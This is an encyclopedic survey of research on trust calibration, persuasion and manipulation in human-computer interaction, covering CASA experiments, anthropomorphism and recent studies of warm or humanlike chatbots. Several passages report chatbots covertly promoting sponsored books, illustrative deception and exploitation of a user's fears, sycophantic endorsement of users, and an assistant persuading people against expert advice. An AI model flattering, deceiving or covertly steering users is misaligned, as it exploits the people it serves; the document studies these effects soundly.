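# Persuasion and Trust Calibration in Human-Computer Interaction

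## Trust, reliance, persuasion and manipulation: the basic distinctions

Human-computer interaction studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. One branch deals with influence, including how far people believe what a system produces, whether they act on it, and how easily it changes their minds. For decades researchers studied these questions mainly in cockpits, control rooms and health programs, but they now also arise in everyday shopping. On Cyber Monday 2026, the online sales day after the American Thanksgiving weekend, clicks from AI services to US retail sites rose 91% from the year before, and visits that began at an AI service ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). These figures don't show whether the chatbots persuaded anyone to buy, since a person who asks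 for a product recommendation may already be close to buying.

A shopper who wants a novel for a long flight asks a bookshop's chatbot which one to buy. The chatbot's replies come from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text. It recommends a title and gives reasons, but the shopper does not know that the shop has instructed the model to favour certain books. The shop is the operator, the business that deploys a model in its own product and writes the model's standing instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments on almost exactly this situation. In them, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored, and in some versions they instructed the chatbot to promote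 those titles.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the shopper buys the recommended novel. The purchase alone does not show that she trusted the chatbot. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The shopper's goal is a good book for the flight. She is uncertain because she cannot read the book first, and slightly vulnerable because she could lose her money and spend ten hours with a dull novel. If she had already read the book and only wanted another copy, her trust in the recommendation would hardly matter.

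Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to put oneself at risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See sorted out these definitions using Ajzen and Fishbein's older model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, such as following a system's advice or handing it a task. Factors other than trust also affect reliance. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A shopper may distrust a chatbot but still buy the book it recommends because her flight boards in ten minutes.

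Users' trust in a system can change with little change in their reliance on it. In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, as Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. A trust questionnaire and a count of followed recommendations therefore measure different things, and a study that uses only one provides little evidence about what the other measures.

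Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, whereas trust is an attitude of the person who trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* names two clear conditions for trustworthiness: being competent to do what the other person is counting on, and being willing to do it. The bookshop's chatbot may know a great deal about novels and still fail the second condition, because the shop has set it up to serve somebody else's interest.

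Many philosophers would object to saying that people trust a chatbot, because they distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier's test, described in the same encyclopedia entry, is that trust leaves a person open to betrayal, while reliance leaves her open only to disappointment. A broken alarm clock, for example, only disappoints its owner. Lee and See concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially machines that speak. In the bookshop case, the designers' intentions are enough to make betrayal possible, since a shopper who discovers the hidden instruction can feel betrayed by the shop.

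Those intentions also appear in Lee and See's account of what trust is based on, which distinguishes performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it does it. In the shopper's case, the chatbot's last two recommendations were good. Process is how the system works, for instance by comparing her favourite books with others. Purpose is why somebody built it and whether that aim fits the shopper's, and Lee and See include here the old question of whether the other party has a motive to lie. People also guess at one of these from another. After two good recommendations, the shopper will tend to infer that the chatbot exists to find her good books, which is false in the sponsored shop even though the evidence for it is sound.

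In Lee and See's model, people decide how much to trust a system partly by weighing evidence, but they also sort it into a familiar category and give it the trust they associate with that category. Their feelings influence them most of all. A program's manner therefore affects how much people trust it. A courteous, expert tone can lead a user to class a program as a helpful expert, and if it isn't one, her expectations will be wrong from the start.

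Much of the model comes from research on trust between people, and Lee and See are wary of applying all of that research to trust in machines. They cite a laboratory study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was a human colleague, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants handed control to the supposed colleague more readily when they thought that they themselves seemed untrustworthy. This concern did not affect decisions to hand control to the machine, which depended more closely on how much participants trusted it.

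### Calibration, misuse and disuse

A user's trust in a system should match how reliable the system is in the case at hand. This match is called trust calibration. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust responds to differences in capability. If one chatbot is far better than another and a user trusts both about equally, her trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether her trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

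Specificity matters because trust can match a system's average accuracy and still be wrong for each subject. Suppose the chatbot is right about plots 90% of the time and about prices 50% of the time. The shopper asks about both equally often and expects it to be right 70% of the time on either subject. Her trust is too low for plots, so she doubts good answers about them, and too high for prices, so she believes bad ones.

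Bad calibration leads to two kinds of failure, whose standard names, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can appear as a failure to monitor the machine or as a biased decision. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed an Airbus A320. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

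According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. People can have understandable reasons for abandoning a technically good system. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding reasonably to experience, but will miss the one real fault. The designers made the mistake by setting the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

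When a system gives advice, misuse means following wrong advice (overreliance), and disuse means rejecting right advice (underreliance). Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers score it with formulas that account for both errors.

A person's general readiness to trust machines is a poor indicator of overreliance or bad calibration. Lee and See discuss a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, among participants who worked with automation of constant reliability, those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this possibility needs more research.

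### Persuasion and manipulation

So far the chatbot could have been an honest adviser that is sometimes wrong. The shop's instruction adds persuasion, which is influence intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour without force. BJ Fogg, a Stanford researcher who made persuasive computers a subject of study, pointed out that a rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas but does not persuade them, because no one intended it. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only when it inherits an intent from people. That intent may come from the people who made the computer, the people who gave it to others (a mother who hands her son an electronic organiser so that he will become tidier) or the users themselves (somebody who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating). The bookshop's chatbot inherits its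 intent from the shop.

Definitions of persuasion differ in how much they cover. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, excludes coercion and deception, so a banner advertisement with a fake virus warning does not count as persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. The wider definition suits experiments on chatbots better, because they usually record that a person changed her mind or her choice, which alone does not show whether she did so for good reasons or bad ones.

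Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around a person's reasoning, for example by deceit or by exploiting distress. Its opposite is rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and offers facts and arguments that the other person can examine and reject. If a chatbot recommends a sponsored novel to a shopper because it is long, well reviewed and close to her taste, and discloses the sponsorship, that is rational persuasion. If it invents a literary prize for the novel, that is deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, which Akbulut and colleagues class as a special case of manipulation. If the shopper has mentioned a fear of flying and the chatbot exploits it until she feels she cannot board without the book, it has manipulated her even if it said nothing false.

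Coercion removes options by force. The shop would be coercing her if it blocked her account until she bought the book. A nudge leaves all the options open but changes how they appear. The usual examples involve people who want others to choose better, such as a cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level, but a seller can use the same technique for profit. In one version of the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In another, it used the same display but was instructed to talk people into choosing the sponsored books.

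Defenders of nudges argue that some option has to come first, so choosing which one cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. The example shows that an unavoidable influence can become objectionable when someone directs it deliberately, but not that every deliberate influence is manipulation. Philosophers have reached no consensus on which nudges are manipulative.

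The phrase "getting around a person's reasoning" is harder to define than it looks. If it means influence that skips deliberation altogether, it covers little beyond hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence. That fits the secret sponsorship well but leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative even though anyone can see them coming. Others count any influence that is not rational, which would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview manipulative. A third group defines manipulation as trickery, meaning leading someone into a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, but this also leaves out nagging. Definitions based on pressure include nagging but leave out quiet tricks. Several authors accept that the word covers both trickery and pressure. This seems the safest course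 for chatbots, because under a definition that required secrecy, a system that applied obvious pressure would not count as manipulative.

It is harder to identify who intends the manipulation with an LLM than in Fogg's examples, because a model can produce a manipulative line that nobody wrote or asked for. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024), the framework on which the DeepMind study builds, cites an earlier account that considers incentives, covertness and harm alongside intent. Akbulut and colleagues approach the problem experimentally, comparing the number of manipulative cues a model produces when instructed to use manipulative techniques with the number it produces when given only a covert goal.

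They also distinguish two harms. In their view, the process of manipulation is always harmful because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide for herself. Whether it also leaves her worse off depends on whether it succeeds and what she then does. The shopper, for example, might be manipulated into buying a novel she loves. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

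### Two lines of research and the chain that joins them

These concepts come from two groups of researchers. One studied operators of automated machines and mostly asked whether they relied on the machines as much as was warranted. In the 1980s, this group worried about people accepting bad advice from computerised decision aids and about safety in nuclear power stations. Muir proposed a model of trust between humans and machines in 1987, and Lee and Moray linked trust and self-confidence to the use of automation in 1994. The other group asked whether a program changed what people did. It began with Fogg (1997), whose *Captology* named the study of "computers as persuasive technologies" and observed that no discipline had yet made it a key focus. Fogg held that a computer can persuade as a tool that makes an action easier, as a medium that provides an experience, or as a social actor that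 praises, thanks or keeps company. Chatbots brought the two questions together because one system gives advice that may be wrong, converses like a social actor, and may carry a seller's instructions. Salvi and colleagues write that when companies have reason to steer customers, trust "becomes the channel through which influence operates".

The resulting chain starts with humanlike cues, which are features such as a name, a voice or the word "I" that invite anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits like feelings or intentions to something that is not human. These cues may raise a user's trust, which may lead her to rely on the system's advice or make her easier to persuade. Either can benefit or harm her. Every link is an empirical claim and can fail. A friendly name may not change trust, and a good argument can persuade someone who does not trust its source at all. Even where the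 earlier links hold, the same act of reliance can help one user and hurt another. Fogg was already listing who gains and who loses in 1998. For a slot machine with animation and narration that make gambling more compelling, he listed the manufacturer and the casinos as gaining and the players as losing money and time. How much a player loses also depends on who she is and what situation she is in, which the term consumer vulnerability describes.

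## Why people respond to software as if it were a person

In the early 1990s, a Stanford University group led by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves began repeating social psychology experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on thirty-five such studies, some of them about television and film, and concluded that "media equal real life", meaning that people apply the same rules to computers and screens as to other people and physical places. The research on computers is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

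Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone, including experts, responds socially to computers. They held that this response is automatic and unconscious, and that plain text on a screen is enough to produce it. If they were right, customers would start treating a bookshop's chatbot with courtesy even if it had no face or name.

### Politeness, flattery and returned confidences

Pupils tell their teacher that the lesson was good but are more truthful with an inspector. People generally get more positive answers when they ask about themselves than when a third party asks about them. These answers are also more alike, because politeness pushes everyone towards the same reply.

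Reeves and Nass tested whether people are polite to a computer that asks them to rate its performance. Twenty-two experienced computer users worked one at a time at a black-and-white screen that displayed only text and buttons. The program taught them twenty facts about Americans, tested them, marked their answers and displayed a message praising its own performance. Half the participants then rated the program on the same machine, and the other half answered the same questions on a second machine across the room. Those who stayed at the first machine rated the program more favorably on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, including "friendly" and "competent", and their ratings varied less. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the second machine with a paper questionnaire, and it was no larger when the computers spoke aloud. Every participant denied having changed a rating to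 be polite.

In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), a study of flattery, forty-one people played a guessing game with a computer. According to *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, a later Japanese study of computer messages and mood, each player thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions about it, and the program then guessed the animal. Some players received praise presented as sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral comments. Compared with the neutral group, players who knew their praise was empty felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. Players who received the supposedly sincere praise responded in much the same way. The experiment showed that knowing the praise was empty did not cancel its effect, but with about fourteen people in each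 group, it could not have shown that empty praise works exactly as well as sincere praise.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, also measured what people did, which matters because ratings take little effort to give. Participants gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they spent longer helping it. Fogg and Nass also found evidence of retaliation.

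*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) brought this research into consumer behaviour. In the first experiment, a computer asked people personal questions. Some participants first read facts about the computer, such as its weight or performance, in sentences that began "this computer". They revealed more about themselves than people whose computer only asked questions. The order of the questions also affected how much people revealed, and Moon's procedure moved gradually towards the intimate ones. In the second experiment, participants had a similar exchange, did a puzzle on paper, and then looked at twenty products on a screen. Half saw the products on the computer they had confided in and half on another one. Those who returned to the same computer liked it more and said they were more likely to buy the products, though no money changed hands. A trivial exchange of information about hardware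 had still affected how people responded to a sales display, and this link between humanlike cues and persuasion is what matters for a shop.

### Habit, make-believe or the programmer

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained these results using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of mindlessness. In a mindless state, a person responds to a familiar context with a category and the habits that go with it, and stops looking for information that would set this case apart. A computer uses words, responds to what the user does, and often does a job that a person used to do, such as teaching. On this account, those features are enough to trigger the habits people have for dealing with a tutor or an adviser, and the user never asks whether those habits fit. A label can have a similar effect. People rated identical news segments more highly when the television set was labelled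 as a specialist in news than when it was labelled for news and entertainment.

Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary explanation. They argued that for almost all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain has no separate way of handling things that only seem to be people. The two explanations are often given together, but they lead to different predictions. If the response is a habit, people can unlearn it in a few years, but if it is an evolved reflex, it should be the same in 2024 as it was in 1994.

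Other explanations don't assume that people respond mindlessly. Users may knowingly play along, as a theatre audience does, or they may be responding to the programmer who wrote the words on the screen. Reeves and Nass replied that no participant reported pretending or thinking of the programmer. This reply is weak because they argue elsewhere in the same book that people cannot report their social responses to machines, and they discount participants' denials of politeness for that reason. People who don't notice that they are being polite may also not notice whom they are being polite to.

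Their other argument is better. Participants who used two machines assumed that one programmer had written the software for both, so if they had been sparing the programmer's feelings, they should have been just as polite on the second machine. But people may find it easier to criticise someone's work on a separate form than on the thing itself. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the question directly by giving everyone the same interaction and telling some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If users always have the programmer in mind, the instruction should change nothing. The results supported the view that people can treat the computer itself as the source. This may be less true of online services, since Hong and Sundar (2011) reported that people using cloud computing shifted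 their attention from the machine to the company providing the service.

An experiment by E.-J. Lee in 2010 suggests that both habit and reflection affect how people respond to computers. Participants liked a flattering computer more than a neutral one, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and dismissed its answers more often. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time. This fits Reeves and Nass's concession that people can overcome a social response with deliberate thought, but rarely do so when tired or distracted.

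The term "media equation" implies that people treat a computer as they would treat a person, which is a stronger claim than that they respond to it socially in some way. Early evidence was against the stronger claim. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people tried harder to appease and engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

### Who anthropomorphises, and when

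Nass and Moon stressed that their participants did not anthropomorphise. A person can be polite to a program without believing that it has feelings, just as a person can rely on a system without trusting it. People differ a great deal in how readily they anthropomorphise. *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, sets out the standard theory of these differences, which has three factors.

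One factor is the knowledge that comes to mind, which the theory calls elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about humans than about any other agent, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. According to the theory, they do this more when thoughts about humans come easily and seem to fit, for example because the thing talks, and less when they have another explanation. An engineer who has trained language models can attribute an odd reply to the training data, whereas a new user may think the software is in a bad mood.

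Another factor is effectance motivation, the need to predict and control one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had intentions gives a person a way to anticipate what it will do. The theory therefore predicts more anthropomorphism towards unpredictable things and among people with a strong need for control. For example, people should anthropomorphise a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question more than a pocket calculator.

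The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the need for company. People who lack connection with others should be quicker to find it in pets, gadgets and programs. This prediction applies both to people who are lonely by disposition and to people who are temporarily isolated, such as a traveller alone in a hotel.

The theory also predicts cultural differences, and researchers have found some. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged scenes of humans with robots. Among East Asian participants, a belief that objects can have spirits was associated with attributing thought to the robots but had no effect on attributing emotion. Among Western participants, the pattern was reversed.

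The theory is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone responds alike, because it predicts that the same chatbot will seem like a companion to one customer and a search box to another. It predicts the direction of each factor's effect but not the size, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much more a lonely customer will be affected.

### The failed replication

Evelien Heyselaar of Radboud University repeated the politeness experiment in 2022, using the original scripts and the same kind of facts, test and self-praise. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the results. The original comparison of the two computer conditions rested on 20 people, whose scores averaged 5.6 when they answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on the other one. The replication had 132 participants, and the average was 5.7 in both conditions.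 The spread of the answers did not differ either.

The original difference was roughly one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology, and a replication with 132 people would have been very unlikely to miss an effect of that size. The new data are still consistent with an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. The replication therefore rules out the large effect that made the original study famous, but it could have missed a weaker politeness effect.

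Heyselaar attributes people's social responses to computers to novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, and a machine that taught and praised was new to them. She points out that social responses also appeared in studies of a voice-operated navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, when such things were unusual. Studies of a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 did not find them. She also cites a study in which people chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

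This account is weak because it sorts technologies into new and old after the results are known. A text chatbot in 2003 was not obviously more familiar than a talking navigation system in 2005. A simpler possibility is that the original effect was much smaller than it looked, or never existed, since samples of ten people per condition often produce large differences by chance. In earlier replication attempts, Chiasson (2004) found little sign of the media equation in children, who were positive about the software whatever it did, and a 2020 attempt to apply the design of *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) to a robot failed.

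Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because they thought the first could access what they entered on the second, since people now assume that computers share data through the internet. Her numbers are compatible with this. Both of her groups scored 5.7, close to the 5.6 of the group that was supposedly being polite in the original study. But the two samples differ in country, decade and equipment, so comparing their raw averages proves little.

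Whichever reading is correct, the evolutionary explanation is the weakest. If the response were built into the brain and text on a screen were enough to trigger it, Dutch students in 2022 should have shown it, unless the suspicion about shared data hid it.

### Whether chatbots bring the effect back

A chatbot that can discuss twenty facts is very different from a program that only recites them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments mostly used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots adapt to the user over time. Freire and colleagues give another reason to expect stronger responses now. Until recently, only people could produce long, varied and fitting replies, so such language had always been good evidence of a mind. They call the resulting impression of a mind linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing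 faces in clouds.

Some researchers have concluded that CASA still applies to chatbots because chatbots are still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* states this as an expectation. The expectation is reasonable, but it weakens as people get used to the technology, and it needs testing. The obvious test would be to have people rate a chatbot either inside the conversation or on an independent form. The recent experiments described below address other questions, and their results are mixed.

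*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 492 participants, using a procedure that builds closeness between strangers through increasingly personal questions. Participants read replies written beforehand either by people or by a language model. In the emotionally engaging exchanges, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers labelled them as human. The label therefore mattered as well as the words, though people may still have felt some closeness to a partner they knew to be a machine. Lew and Walther (2023) describe two rival theories of the social response to software. One, descended from CASA, holds that the content of a message triggers the response, while the other gives more weight to what people expect of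 the source. The labelling result favours the second theory, or at least a mixture of the two.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 3,552 people played two-person economic games for money. Players were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when a language model was involved, even though their choices affected other people. If people automatically treated the model as a person, its involvement should have made no difference.

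Findings about flattery have held up better than findings about politeness, but with a limit. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Compliments raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a social presence. When the chatbot both complimented users and changed its opinion to match theirs, they became sceptical. This looks closer to Lee's result, where people liked the flatterer but doubted what it told them, than to Fogg and Nass's, where players enjoyed praise they knew was empty. The question matters in practice because current models flatter users without a researcher telling them to. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often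 than people did.

People also seem to reveal more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they know it is not. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports this effect in a study of only 22 participants, who may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* comes close to testing Heyselaar's idea that responses fade. It repeated, with small changes, a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, conversational style. The style still made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment. Users may have got used to the style, or the first study may have overestimated the effect, as first studies often do.

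Recent work supports the view that people respond socially to chatbots, but not that they treat chatbots and humans the same way. People respond to warmth, praise and confidences from a program, but they respond differently when they believe these come from a person. Some researchers now think that frequent users develop separate habits for machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes this proposal, in which "human-media" scripts gradually replace interpersonal ones when people interact with machines. That would explain why someone can say "please" to a chatbot and still cheat it in a game. It also means that results from inexperienced users may not hold for the same people a year later.

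### The kinds of humanlike cue

Researchers have varied many features under the heading of humanlikeness. Freire and colleagues list names, voices, faces, turn-taking, emotional language and the use of "I". Nass and his colleagues thought some of the same features were responsible for people's social responses to software, along with attention to the user and taking a role that people usually fill. These cues fall into four groups.

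| Group | Cues | Example from a bookshop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I" and "we", polite phrases, small talk, an informal tone | "I'd be glad to help you choose" |
| Behaviour | taking turns, fitting replies, remembering, praising, doing a person's job | It brings up the thriller she bought last month |
| Appearance | a name, a face, a voice, a body | It has the name Clara and a portrait |
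| Claimed inner life | statements of feelings, tastes, wishes or personal memories | "That ending made me cry" |

The groups make the old experiments easier to interpret. Nass and his colleagues deliberately removed nearly everything but behaviour from the politeness study. The program had no picture or sound in its basic version, wrote "this computer" where a person would write "I", and never mentioned emotions. It only taught, tested and praised. Moon's computer gave information about its own hardware, but it claimed no inner life either. A present-day chatbot can easily combine all four groups, which is a good reason not to assume that results from the 1990s carry over in either direction.

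Many newer studies vary several groups of cues at once. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, for example, compares packages of cues in an adviser that openly identifies itself as AI. This design can show that a package has an effect, but not whether the face or the friendly wording caused it.

Claims of an inner life also differ from cues such as a name or a portrait because they are assertions and can be false. A reader who believes the sentence about crying over a novel credits the program with experience as well as competence. Psychologists treat these as separate attributions, since a person can think a system plans and communicates very well without believing that it feels anything.

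## Whether humanlike and warm chatbots are trusted more

Companies that make chatbots and critics of chatbots often assume that people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. Companies hope this will attract users, and critics fear it will lead people to trust chatbots more than they should. Some evidence supports the assumption. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted chatbot more as a financial adviser, although its guidance was worse.

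The assumption that people trust humanlike chatbots more combines the claim that humanlike cues make people see a chatbot as more human with the claim that people who see it as more human trust it more. Cues may make a chatbot seem more human without raising trust.

### What people notice in a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested both claims in two studies with 3,500 people from ten countries. In the first study, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human.

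Afterwards, 68% of the participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious to some degree. The researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and hardly anyone mentioned warmth. More common answers were how the conversation flowed (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%), how fast it replied (22.5%), and whether it seemed authentic (18.4%).

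The gap between 75% and less than 0.5% comes largely from how the researchers asked. People may not have thought about consciousness until they saw a rating scale labelled "conscious", and they may pick a high number without much conviction. With the open question, however, people may leave out things they take for granted. Its percentages are also rough. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and when two researchers sorted a sample by hand, they often disagreed. The 32% could therefore be off by several points, but it is unlikely that the sorting missed a large group of people who wrote about consciousness.

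People in different countries also differed in how humanlike they found the same chatbot. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

### More human, but not more trusted

For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries and had each person talk to one of four versions of a chatbot. The versions combined two designs with two levels of sociability. In one design, the chatbot had a human emoji, a local name such as Alex, an informal tone, and replies of varying length and speed. In the other, it had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies. The more sociable versions showed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the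 user's style, while the less sociable versions kept to facts and the task.

Participants rated the version with both sets of humanlike cues 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale than the version with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. The paper's abstract calls the increase reliable "across all sampled countries", but the version with both sets had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could have missed modest effects in Egypt, India and Japan.

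The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using an economic game played for real money. Each participant had 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The points tripled on the way, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. If a player sent 40 points, the chatbot received 120. She finished with 120 points if it returned 60, and with 60 if it returned nothing. Players therefore had reason to send more if they expected the chatbot to return more.

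People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust ratings in the questionnaire did not rise significantly overall either. The cues did lead participants to send more messages to the most humanlike version, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

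The game is a narrow test of trust. The researchers told players that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, and in a game with only one round, it would then have no reason to return anything. Players therefore had the same reason to be careful with the friendly version as with the plain one. The game also measures whether people expect the chatbot to share money, not whether they expect its answers to be right. The questionnaire results are more useful here because the researchers asked people directly whether they trusted the chatbot's information, and these results agree with those of the game.

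Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the cues did not make the chatbot seem more competent, more intelligent or closer to the user's goals. This fits Lee and See's account, in which people base trust on what a system does, how it works and what it is for. A name and a few emojis give people little information about any of these. However, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that their participants chatted about harmless subjects, and that the result may not hold for someone who wants medical or financial advice.

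The overall average may also hide opposite reactions. In Brazil, humanlike cues raised stated trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but no added warmth lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users are familiar with humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic, but they did not test this. They treat the country results as exploratory, which is reasonable because three comparisons for each of six outcomes in six countries make 108 tests, and about five of those would look significant by chance even if the cues had no effect. A new experiment in only Brazil and Japan, with far more people in each, could settle whether the difference is real.

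### A warm assistant that argues against experts

Trust matters more when a chatbot contradicts somebody. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to consider the budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

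The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its manner varied. The warm version praised the participant's questions and added emojis. The tailored version announced that it would explain things in terms of the participant's own job, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. Confidence in the experts fell by the following number of points:

| | Untailored | Tailored |
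|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant, which used no praise, emojis or personal references, persuaded people most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring cut its effect by more than half. Adding both reduced the effect less, from 11.5 to 8.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Warmth did not appear to make the chatbots more persuasive, but the study does not show that it generally makes them less so. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, the difference was only about two points, which could easily be chance. The researchers can only guess why warmth hurt the untailored assistant. For example, praise may make people suspect an attempt to persuade them, or emojis may look incompetent in a discussion of flood risk. The warm and neutral assistants also differed only modestly, since participants already rated the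 neutral ones 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.4 for the warm ones. Current models are friendly by default, so an experimenter's attempt to make them friendlier may add little.

Decisions followed a different pattern from confidence. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant, with rates between 54% and 60% in all four versions. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on these decisions or on stated trust. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly considered the assistant less honest and more biased but were more likely to follow it, which is another sign that people's trust in an assistant does not always match their reliance on it.

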